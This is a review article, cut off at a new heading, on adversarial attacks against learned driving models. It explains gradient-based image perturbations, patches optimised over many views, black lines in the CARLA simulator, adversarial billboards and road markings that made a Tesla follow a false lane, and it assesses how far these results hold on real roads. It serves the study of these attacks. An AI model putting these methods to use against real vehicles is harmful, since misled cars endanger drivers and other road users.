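# Adversarial attacks on end-to-end driving models and the evidence that they work on real roads

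## How learned driving systems work and what an attacker can change

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns a car's sensor input (mostly camera images) into steering commands or a trajectory. A trajectory is the sequence of positions and headings that the car will follow over the next few seconds. Older designs use separate programs to find other cars, predict where they will go, and pick a way between them. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the network's input, computed to make the network produce a wrong output. The change may be a faint pattern spread over a whole image or a printed sheet lying on the asphalt. Researchers have studied such attacks on driving models since 2017. Much of this research has used recorded video or simulators, so how well the attacks work on real roads is a separate question.

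### Four kinds of system

The first learned driving systems were steering networks. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small network from 1989, steered a vehicle on public roads, and NVIDIA later applied the idea with far more data and computing power. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, on roughly 72 hours of human driving. The human steering angle was its only training signal, and nobody taught it what a road edge looks like. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. It takes one image from a front camera and outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. They used the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road. NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*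 (2017), calls the network PilotNet. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Lane centring is the driver-assistance function that steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe three steps. A network finds the lane lines in a cropped part of the camera image. Control software lays a path midway between the lines and calculates the steering angle that follows it best. The actuators then turn the wheels. In the production system they studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, so an attack has to keep working over successive frames. Even if a single bad frame makes the software command a turn of 90 degrees, the steering angle can change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame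 arrives, which at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

In that design only the line detector learns from data, so it is not strictly end-to-end. openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, is closer. Its vision model outputs a target path, which conventional controllers turn into steering, throttle and braking (*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, 2024). The version that Gao, Liu and colleagues started from in *Lao Siji* (2026) has about 380 million weights, some 1,500 times as many as PilotNet. It keeps its lane and follows the car in front, but cannot turn at an intersection.

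City driving requires more than following a lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from predicting controls directly towards richer plans, with TransFuser as an early example and UniAD as the turning point. TransFuser combines camera images with laser range scans (lidar) using a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can influence every other part. Planners of this kind typically work on a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid laid over the ground around the car in which each cell holds numbers that the network has computed from the sensor data. A metre is the same size everywhere on this grid, whereas in a camera image it shrinks with distance.

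*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a network whose modules use the feature map to track other road users, mark lanes and dividers, forecast everyone's movements and predict which patches of ground will be occupied. A final module takes a command (left, right or straight on) and outputs the points that the car should drive through. While the car is driving, a further calculation pushes those points away from ground that the network predicts will be occupied. This safeguard relies on the network's own predictions, so an image change that removes a car from the feature map can also stop the safeguard from moving the points away from that car.

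*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces UniAD's dense grids of predictions with vectors, using short lines for lane dividers and road edges and arrows for the movements of other road users. It has three rules about keeping clear of others, staying inside the road edge and following the lane's direction, but they act only as penalties during training and are not enforced while the model is driving.

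Several newer planners choose a trajectory by scoring a fixed list of candidates and taking the highest-scoring one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) examine four such planners, the largest with 16,384 candidates. None of them checks its choice afterwards against the geometry of the scene. If a safe and an unsafe candidate have similar scores, a small change in the image can reverse their ranking.

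The most recent driving models are vision-language-action models, which take images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning about the scene. Examples include *ORION* (2025), AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1. Developers fine-tuned the last two by reinforcement learning, rewarding trajectories that scored well. An attacker can target the text input as well as the pixels.

### Learning by imitation

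Steering networks and planners learn mainly by imitation. Engineers record a human driver, pair each image x with what the driver did, y, and adjust the network f to minimize the average of (f(x) − y)² over all pairs. Good drivers rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A network trained on these recordings alone drifts a little, reaches a position that no training image covers, and drifts further. To correct this, Bojarski and colleagues added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, plus artificially shifted and rotated views, each with a steering label that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. Another remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), is to let the network drive, have an expert supply the right action for the situations it reaches, and train it again. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to openpilot in AlpaSim,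 a simulator that redraws recorded real streets from the car's current position. The shipped model scored zero in 247 of 433 test scenes. Adding a route input and training on human recordings reduced that number to 91, and training on the model's own mistakes reduced it to about 35. An attacker has to overcome this learned tendency to steer back on course.

### Open and closed loop

If an error leaves a car pointing 1 degree away from its lane at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car moves sideways by 20 × sin 1°, or about 0.35 metres, every second. With the US highway lane and vehicle widths that Sato and colleagues use, a centred car leaves its lane after moving 0.735 metres sideways. That takes about 2.1 seconds, which is less than the 2.5 seconds they give as a driver's average reaction time. If the error instead makes the car keep turning by 1 degree per second, the sideways distance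 grows with the square of the time, reaching 0.17 metres after one second, 0.70 after two and 1.6 after three.

The network normally corrects a steering error because the next frames show the lane off to one side. A test must show whether it still does so under attack. Open-loop evaluation, which scores outputs on recorded images, can't show this because the next image comes from the recording regardless of the network's last output, so an error can neither grow nor be corrected. On the road, a small error repeated for two seconds might put the car in the next lane, even though a large error in a single frame might have no effect.

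In closed-loop evaluation, each of the driving model's outputs changes what the camera records next. A simple simulator NVIDIA used in 2016 shifted recorded video to match the position the car would have reached, and reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Current simulators either build an artificial world, as the open-source CARLA does, or redraw real scenes. Even in a closed-loop test, other vehicles may not react to the attacked car. In Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim tests, they replay their recorded movements.

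### How researchers score a drive

The simplest open-loop measure is the distance in metres between the planned points and those the human driver went through. VAD's average error on the nuScenes dataset is 0.72 metres, and it falls to 0.37 when the network also receives the car's own motion data. That data adds no information about the road, so the drop suggests that a planner can score better on this measure by continuing the car's current motion.

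A better one is the PDM score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which judges a four-second plan against recorded traffic:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits something static such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on drivable ground and 0 otherwise. The bracket is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress along the route, each scored between 0 and 1. A plan that scores 0.8 on progress and 1 on everything else gets 11/12, or about 0.92, but it would get zero if one corner of the car crossed the road edge. Papers usually multiply the score by 100. The extended PDM score adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping.

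For closed-loop driving the usual figure is CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* the penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction: by a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and hits one static object scores

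80 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 31.2

Driving scores need to be reported with the Leaderboard version. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds coefficients instead of multiplying factors, so the same drive scores 80 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.6), or about 34.8. CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had worked out that stopping partway could score higher than finishing the route. It advises against comparing the new scores with those from version 2.0.

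*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven planners, distance error was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving score. UniAD, for example, had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in its table give −0.14, and with seven planners neither value differs reliably from zero. The PDM score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but that result comes from only eight planners.

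In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, DrivoR, a planner that scores candidate trajectories, has a higher PDM score than their own model (93.7 against 88.5) but a much lower score in AlpaSim (0.349 against 0.907, out of 1). Part of the AlpaSim gap arises because they trained their model there and ran DrivoR unchanged. Even so, a high score on recorded images is weak evidence that a planner can stay on course once its own errors affect the car's position, with or without an attacker.

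Studies of attacks add two measures. Lateral deviation is the sideways distance in metres between the car and the path it should follow. Attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's criterion, but criteria vary so much between studies that the percentage alone means little. Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, which requires a deviation of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, an attack with a 100% success rate caused collisions in only about a quarter to a half of the scenes.

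### The attack as an optimisation

Training changes a network's weights so that its error falls. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the error rises. Let x be the clean image, d the change and L a loss, a number that grows as the output f(x + d) gets worse in the way the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d)), with no entry of d larger than e in either direction

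L can be the steering command for a steering network, or the average sideways distance of the planned points for a planner.

The gradient of L gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes. If the network were linear, the best attack would move every value by the full e, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and the loss would rise by e times the sum of all the gradients' sizes. Each contribution is tiny, but a camera image has hundreds of thousands of values or more, and the contributions all push the same way. This is how a change too faint to notice can swing the output. Real networks are not linear, so attackers take small steps and recompute the gradient each time. The method is projected gradient descent (here it climbs, since the aim is a larger loss), and one step is

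d ← P( d + a · sign(∇L) )

where a is the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to d. P, the projection, trims any entry that has gone beyond e and keeps x + d a valid image.

A common budget is e = 8/255. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each number can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Bouzidi and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255, which needs one or two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. That is too slow for a camera delivering ten or more frames a second. Attacking a moving car would therefore require faster hardware, or one change that works on every frame.

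The gradient also has to pass through the whole system, but some parts block it. One is the step that picks the top-scoring candidate from a list. Bouzidi and colleagues replace this step, for the gradient calculation only, with an average of all candidates weighted by their scores. In lane centring, the control software between the detected lines and the steering angle blocks the gradient. Sato and colleagues avoid this software by using a loss function that favours bending the detected lines.

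### Patches that survive a change of view

An adversarial patch covers only one surface, such as a piece of road, a billboard or the back of a van, but it can use any colours a printer can produce. It can be placed on a real street, where an attacker can't change every pixel of the camera's view by 3%. As the car approaches, the patch grows in the image, tilts and changes brightness, so a pattern computed for one view usually fails in the next.

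Expectation over transformations optimises the patch for many views at once. The attacker picks a range of rotations, shifts, sizes and lighting conditions, and maximises the average loss over random draws from that range. In practice, each step applies one or a few random transformations, computes the gradient and adjusts the patch slightly. Over thousands of steps, patterns that work from only one angle average out.

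The average treats the views as independent, but on a road each view depends on the earlier ones. If the patch pulls the car to the right in one frame, the next frame shows the road from further right, and the patch has to work from there. Sato and colleagues therefore add a model of the car's motion and compute each view from the steering that the earlier frames caused. A printed patch also differs from a computed one. Bouzidi and colleagues classify their patches as physical attacks, but "simulated patches" is more accurate, because software pasted them onto vehicles in recorded images and nobody printed them.

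### What the attacker knows and where the change enters

Computing a gradient requires full knowledge of the network, including its weights. An attack that relies on this knowledge is called white-box. An attacker can get it by buying or renting the same car model and reverse-engineering it, or by downloading openpilot. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the image encoder but not the planner. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only what can be observed from outside. He can try inputs and watch the response, or compute the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter version in which the attacker cannot even query the target. White-box studies dominate the wider literature. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tabulates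 29 attacks on camera-based perception, of which 20 assume full access. Such results show what is possible in the worst case, but not how likely it is.

In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene or disturbs the camera, so the camera itself delivers the altered image. Altering a road surface, a sign or an object requires no access to the car and affects every passing camera, but distance, weather and the printer's colours all degrade the computed pattern. To disturb the camera, an attacker can use sound waves to upset its image stabiliser and smear the picture, or electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across it.

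An attacker with access to the data path between the camera and the driving computer can set pixel values exactly, and the 8/255 budget describes this digital case. The attacker must first break into the car's electronics, and someone who has done that may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Sahu and colleagues test blur, interference and a digital attack in CARLA while leaving lidar and the other sensors untouched, which isolates how much a driving model depends on its cameras. They produce the blur and coloured strips in software, so they test how the driving model responds, not how hard it is to disturb a real camera on a moving car.

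## The first failures found in steering networks, 2017–2019

Early searches for failures in steering networks came out of software testing, where a tester normally runs a program on an input and compares its output with the correct one. For a steering network, the correct output exists only for recorded images, which come with the human driver's steering angle. If a tester darkens an image or adds fog, the altered image has no recorded angle to compare against. Two papers from 2017 addressed this problem. One compared several networks with each other, and the other assumed that the right steering angle stays the same when the weather changes.

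### Comparing networks with each other

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied differential testing, a technique already used on compilers, to three steering networks. The tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and looks for differences in their outputs. All three networks followed the design of NVIDIA's 2016 network. One copied it, another set its starting weights differently, and the third had fewer layers and added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All three learned from 101,396 images that the online school Udacity had released for a self-driving competition.

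The search starts from an ordinary image on which the networks agree. It picks one network at random and changes the image by gradient ascent, in small steps that increase

(the other networks' scores for the agreed answer) − λ1 × (the chosen network's score for it) + λ2 × (the output of one inactive neuron)

The first two terms push the chosen network's output away from the others'. The last term rewards activating a part of the network that no earlier test has activated. λ1 and λ2 set how much each aim counts. To keep the images plausible, Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small black spots like dirt on the lens.

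Changing only the lighting in 2,000 starting images produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network. Finding the first one took about half a second on a laptop. In one example, a network steered left on a bend but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, but they inferred it from the network's output on a single image, without testing it in a car or a simulator.

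A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and the method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. That argument is weak for these three networks, which were trained on the same images and had nearly the same design.

### Rain, fog and a tolerance for steering

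*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needed only one network at a time. A road bends the same way in rain as in sunshine, so the steering angle should hardly change when rain appears in the picture. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, but not what either output should be.

The team changed brightness and contrast, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred images, and added rain and fog with Photoshop effects. They counted a failure when a changed image broke this rule:

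(human's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

The human's angle is the one recorded for the original image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images. A larger λ allows larger errors, and the main results use λ = 5. The paper scales angles so that 1 means 25 degrees and reports MSEs of 0.05 to 0.10 for its three networks. Taken at face value, those figures allow errors of roughly 12 to 18 degrees, so the rule catches only large mistakes.

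The three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's competition. Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 failures across them. Fog accounted for 4,448, of which 4,112 came from Rambo. Rain caused 741, of which 650 came from Chauffeur. The researchers reviewed the flagged images and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms.

The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, λ. Doubling it from 5 to 10 cuts the rain failures from 741 to 63 and the fog failures from 4,448 to 2,801. The totals are useful for finding which network is weak against which change, but they don't measure how often a car would fail in bad weather.

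Rotation causes a different problem, because turning an image far enough changes the correct steering angle. For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues therefore kept only settings that left the network's average error close to its normal level. This removes unfair tests, but also any fair test on which the network has a high average error.

They also tried to fix Epoch by retraining it with two thirds of the foggy and rainy images added to its training data, then tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, while its error on ordinary images fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. The test images had the same Photoshop effects as the training images, so the improvement may not carry over to real weather.

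### Neuron coverage

Both papers guided their searches with neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates:

neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Counting activated neurons is an idea adapted from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because every input runs the same code. In Pei and colleagues' comparison, ten random images ran every line of code but activated at most 3.9% of the neurons in the three steering networks.

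That makes neuron coverage the more informative of the two numbers, but there is little evidence that raising it helps a tester find more failures. Pei and colleagues ran their search with and without the coverage term, but only on networks that read handwritten digits. Over three runs, the term raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. They argue that the remaining images were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image. Their figures therefore show larger changes to the images, not necessarily a wider variety of failures.

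Tian and colleagues examined neuron coverage in steering networks a few months later. They computed the rank correlation between an image's neuron coverage and the network's steering angle for that image. It was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even Epoch's high correlation links coverage only to the steering angle, not to errors. One hundred ordinary images activated 97% of the neurons in Rambo's largest part, yet Rambo produced about three quarters of all the failures in the study. A test set can therefore reach nearly full coverage of a network and still miss most of its faults.

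The coverage figure also depends on the threshold, which Pei and colleagues set at values from 0 to 0.75 in different experiments and Tian and colleagues set at 0.2. Neither team checked whether a search guided by coverage finds more steering failures than a random search with the same number of images. The steering failures they found are real network outputs, but there is little evidence that neuron coverage measures how thoroughly someone has tested a driving model.

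### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) ran tests in the CARLA simulator in which steering errors moved the car, unlike in the tests above. They drew black lines on the simulated road, let a network drive over them, and recorded whether the car left its lane or hit something. A human driver would take such lines for skid marks and ignore them.

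A line is much simpler than a computed pattern with thousands of free pixels. Boloor and colleagues described a single line by two numbers, its position across the road and its angle. A pair of parallel lines needs one more, the gap between them. Length and width stayed fixed. With so few numbers, an attacker can try combinations in the simulator and keep the ones that work, without needing the network's gradient. This also avoids computing a gradient through the simulator, which redraws the road as the car moves.

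The team tested the two driving networks that came with CARLA 0.8.2. One had learned by imitating human drivers. It received the camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and controlled steering, throttle and brake. The other had learned by reinforcement, from rewards for good driving. Each run lasted six to ten seconds, at ten images per second. The team used a straight road, a right-hand bend and a left-hand bend, on both the training map and one the networks had not seen, in clear weather, in rain and at sunset.

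The first paper ranked the patterns by the sum of the steering commands over all the images in which the lines were visible. Positive values mean right, so an attacker who wants the car to veer left looks for the lowest sum. The search simply tried the combinations in turn. For the right-hand bend, Boloor and colleagues compared 375 double-line patterns and found that the ones with the lowest steering sums looked very similar to the ones that caused the hardest collisions. The most reliable patterns lay at angles between 90 and 115 degrees, and narrow gaps worked slightly better than wide ones.

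Under attack, the car was far more likely to leave the road or crash on right-hand bends than on straight roads or left-hand bends. The network trained by reinforcement learning failed more often than the one trained by imitation, and some patterns worked against both.

To find out why the lines worked, the team traced the strongest activity in the imitation network back to the parts of the image that caused it. On the clean right-hand bend, the network followed the double yellow line and steered right, with a command of +0.58. With the black lines on the road, most of the activity came from the lines, and the command changed to −0.18, a left turn. On an ordinary left-hand bend, the activity came mainly from the curb and the command was −0.24. Boloor and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the painted lines as it would to a curb. The explanation fits the images, but they call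 it speculation, and it rests on only one image for each situation.

### Bayesian optimisation of the lines

In their second paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues let the two lines lie at independent angles, so each pattern takes four numbers to describe. At the same resolution, this raises the number of combinations from 1,440 for parallel lines to 12,960. They put a full sweep at about 45 days for a single road on one graphics card, but at their own figure of 20 to 40 seconds per run it would take three to six days. Either way, most of that time is spent on patterns that have no effect.

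Bayesian optimisation spends the runs more carefully. It builds a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of any untried pattern from the scores of the patterns tried so far. The model gives a best guess, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is small close to patterns already tried and large far from them. The next pattern to try is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score yet, y:

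EI = (μ − y) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y) / σ

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted score of 10.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a predicted score of 9 with an uncertainty of 4. The expected improvement is about 0.54 for the first and 1.15 for the second, so the search tries the second. After each run it updates the model and chooses again.

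Boloor and colleagues gave each search 1,000 runs, of which the first 400 were random and the other 600 followed the model. The method did no better than random search during the random phase, but after that it found successful patterns much faster than random search or a coarse grid on all three roads.

They also compared three objectives, that is, three ways to score a run:

- the sum of the steering commands, as in the first paper
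- the absolute steering difference: for each image, the size of the difference between the command with the lines and the command without them, added up over the run
- the path deviation: the distance between the car's positions with and without the lines, combined over the run

The table shows the percentage of the 600 guided runs that had each outcome. A run can appear in several columns, since a car that crosses the oncoming lane may then leave the road and hit something.

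| Road | Objective | Safe | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | Steering sum | 18.2 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Path deviation | 64.6 | 35.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Absolute difference | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Steering sum | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Path deviation | 23.8 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Straight | Absolute difference | 22.7 | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
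| Right bend | Steering sum | 72.2 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Right bend | Path deviation | 57.2 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Right bend | Absolute difference | 0 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

The results depended heavily on the search objective. On the straight road, 99% of runs were safe when the search used the steering sum, which would have made the network seem almost immune. When the search used the absolute difference, 77% of runs on the same road ended up in the opposite lane.

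The steering sum fails because the imitation network corrects its course. Its developers had trained it from randomly shifted starting positions, so it had learned to steer back. If the lines make the car steer right by 0.2 for five images and the network then steers left by 0.2 for the next five, the sum is zero. A car that drove straight would have the same sum, even though the attacked car may already have crossed the lane line. The absolute difference, added over the ten images, is 2. On the left-hand bend, a successful pattern also changed the throttle and made the car speed up, which the steering sum doesn't measure. With the absolute difference, however, the attacker can no longer choose which way the car veers.

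Crashes remained harder to cause when the car was driving straight than on the right-hand bend. The best objective produced collisions in only 7.5% of straight runs, against 95.2% on the right-hand bend. None of the three objectives produced a collision on the left-hand bend.

These percentages describe runs that an optimiser chose because it predicted they would succeed, so once it has found a pattern that works, it tries many similar ones. The 95.2% therefore does not estimate how often a random black line, or a real skid mark, would cause a collision.

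The last attack in the second paper tries to send the car along a route the attacker chooses. Boloor and colleagues first recorded the steering as the car drove through a junction under the attacker's preferred command. They then restored the original command and searched for lines on the road that made the steering match the recording. An attempt succeeded only if the car took the attacker's route without any infraction. The lines sometimes overrode the explicit navigation command, but not reliably. When the car was told to turn right, the attack succeeded in 25.9% of attempts to send it straight and 1.4% of attempts to send it left. When the car was told to turn left, the success rates were 23.7% for sending it straight and 14.3% for sending it right. When it was told to go straight, they were 14.8% for sending it right and zero for sending it left.

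Both papers call the lines physical adversarial examples. The lines existed only in CARLA, and nobody painted one on a real road.

### Billboards and roadside signs

Other researchers did print their patterns. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, computed an image for a billboard beside the road that would disturb a steering network all the way past it. Their objective adds up the damage over every frame i of a recorded drive:

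maximise Σ L( f(x_i + p_i(Δ)), A_i )

Δ is the printed pattern, and p_i(Δ) is that pattern with its size and slant adjusted to match frame i. f is the steering network, L is the loss, and A_i is the correct steering angle for frame i.

A spot on the billboard that should be red for one frame may need to be blue for the next. The algorithm therefore changes only the few pixels that matter most for each frame, and it keeps a change if the total error rises. It penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and corrects for the camera and the light. For this correction, the researchers filmed the board in a single known colour, measured how far the colour in the video was from the true one, and adjusted the pattern by the difference.

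In the digital tests, they pasted the patterns into seven recorded scenes and ran four networks on them. The average steering error reached 41.93 degrees in the worst case. The most resistant network had errors between 0.44 and 25.01 degrees, depending on the scene. It was trained with dropout and on images cropped to show only the road surface. The cropping plausibly explains its resistance, since a network trained on the road alone is less likely to react to something beside it.

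For the physical tests, the researchers put up a billboard on a campus and filmed it from a moving car. They used the video to compute the pattern, pasted a printout on the board and drove past again at 20 mph, recording from about 30 metres before the board. They repeated this in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk. On the new videos, the steering networks' average error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees. The researchers had no autonomous vehicle, so a person drove the car throughout. To compensate, they also computed the pattern from drives in which the driver deliberately wandered off course, which gave them some of the views a misled car would have.

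A billboard covered in computed colours looks odd. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, wanted a sign that people could not tell from the original. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator here has two goals: to produce a sign that the discriminator accepts as the original, and to make the steering network err when the sign replaces the original in a video. Its total loss is

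L = L_GAN + λ · β · exp(−E / β)

where L_GAN measures how easily the discriminator spots the fake, E is the change in steering that the sign causes, and λ and β are constants. As E grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so a lower loss means a better disguise, a larger steering error or both. The generator works on clips of 20 frames, which favours signs that stay effective as the car approaches. The team rebuilt the steering networks to take such clips as well, so they did not test the original single-image versions.

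Kong and colleagues report average steering errors of up to 21.85 degrees in digital tests and up to 19.17 degrees in physical ones. For the physical tests, they printed adversarial signs, pasted them on roadside objects, filmed them while driving past and analysed the videos afterwards. They also mention an online driving test that imitates a real drive.

The effect of a steering error of about 20 degrees depends on whether the angle is measured at the steering wheel or the front wheels. Both billboard papers describe the angles in the Udacity data as those of the steering wheel, while Tian and colleagues describe angles from the same competition as those of the front wheels. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns roughly 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels. An error of 20 degrees at the front wheels would put a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres into a turn with a radius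 of about 7 metres, nearly as tight as a U-turn. The same error at the steering wheel would produce a gentle curve with a radius of more than 100 metres. If the smaller error lasted two seconds at 20 mph, it would still move the car sideways by well over a metre, enough to leave a lane. But a recorded video can't show whether the error would last that long.

Zhou and colleagues convert degrees of steering error into metres of sideways movement by multiplying the car's speed, the time between steering decisions and the sine of the error. At 40 mph and one decision every 0.2 seconds, an error of 16.24 degrees moves the car one metre sideways. This assumes the car points 16 degrees off course immediately, but a real car has to turn its wheels before its heading changes. At the steering limit of the production system described earlier, the first 16 degrees would alone take about 0.65 seconds.

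### Small networks and recorded drives

These studies showed that steering networks react to things that have no bearing on where the road goes, such as the brightness of the picture, fog, a black line or an advertisement. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, black lines sent a car into the wrong lane or into an obstacle, even though the network could correct its steering as new images came in. The billboard experiments showed that a printed pattern can still cause steering errors when a real camera films it in changing light, but they found those errors mainly on recordings of a car that a human was driving. None of these studies had yet tested a printed pattern in front of a real car that steered itself.

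The networks were also small and simple. The three in Pei and colleagues' study had between 844 and 1,560 neurons. Most of the networks steered from a single image, without using the previous image or a map. The CARLA results come from two networks and two small towns in an early version of the simulator.

Path-predicting systems such as openpilot, planners such as TransFuser, UniAD and VAD, and vision-language-action models have largely replaced these steering networks, so the failure counts and steering errors from 2017 to 2019 can't be carried over to current cars. Later work did build on the methods. Searches over a handful of numbers in a simulator grew into automated searches over whole roads and traffic situations, and computing a pattern over all the frames of a car's approach became the basis for road patches that attack lane centring in production cars.

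## Attacks on lane centring in production cars, 2019–2021

Between 2019 and 2021, security researchers attacked two lane-centring systems that ordinary drivers were using, Tesla's Autopilot and comma.ai's openpilot. These systems steered the car themselves, whereas in the billboard and road-sign experiments a person drove and researchers looked for steering errors in the recordings. The Tesla followed false markings on a real road. The researchers who attacked openpilot measured much more, but they never laid a full-size patch in front of a moving car.

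### False lanes for a Tesla

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reverse-engineered the Autopilot software of a Model S 75. They had full control of the car's Autopilot computer and could steer the car with a gamepad, even at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. Their lane attack does not require access to the computer, because it changes only the road.

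*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes how Tencent Keen Security Lab first tested the idea by painting three tiny squares into a camera image. The vision software recognised the squares as a lane with high confidence. The team then put white stickers on a stretch of road that had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues put the length of the sticker pattern at less than 5 metres. The car followed the false lane into the path of oncoming traffic. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reports that Elon Musk praised the lab's work.

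Tesla considered the scenario unrealistic and expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The first objection is partly reasonable, because lane centring normally works on roads with lane lines and the stickers were on a road without them. Whether the second holds depends on how much time the driver has to take over.

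Attackers can also make false lane lines with light. In the Phantom attack, Ben Nassi and colleagues misled a Tesla at night by projecting lane lines from a drone (Sato and Chen, 2021, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*). Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) note in *Too Good to Be Safe* that the attack works only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice it.

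Jing and colleagues, several of whom worked at Tencent's lab, looked for solid markings that a driver would overlook. They used the same car model and software version as the 2019 report. Testing stickers by hand would have taken too long, so they automated the search. They found where the graphics processor's memory holds Autopilot's camera image and where it holds the output, a grid of 640 by 416 numbers showing where Autopilot has detected lanes. They could then insert a marking into the image, run Autopilot's network on it and read out the detected lane.

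The researchers described each marking by its measurements on the road and used a model of the camera to convert these into pixels, so a successful marking was easy to reproduce on the ground. They searched for markings that were hard to see but produced a clearly visible lane in the output. Of five search methods, particle swarm optimisation worked best. It keeps a group of candidate markings and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best found by the group.

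Jing and colleagues call this a black-box attack because they did not know the network's weights and computed no gradients. But to find the markings, they had to read and change the memory of a car they had reverse-engineered, which gave them much more access than an outside observer has. A later attacker would need only the finished markings.

"Too Good to Be Safe" (Jing et al., 2021) reports that unobtrusive road markings made a Tesla Model S detect a false lane and misled the car while it was steering itself. The paper attributes this to an overly sensitive lane detector, hence its title. A less sensitive detector might miss real lane lines, which are often worn and faint. This study and Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 study of the Model S both tested software from 2018, so their results may not hold for later versions.

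### Leaving a marked lane before the driver can react

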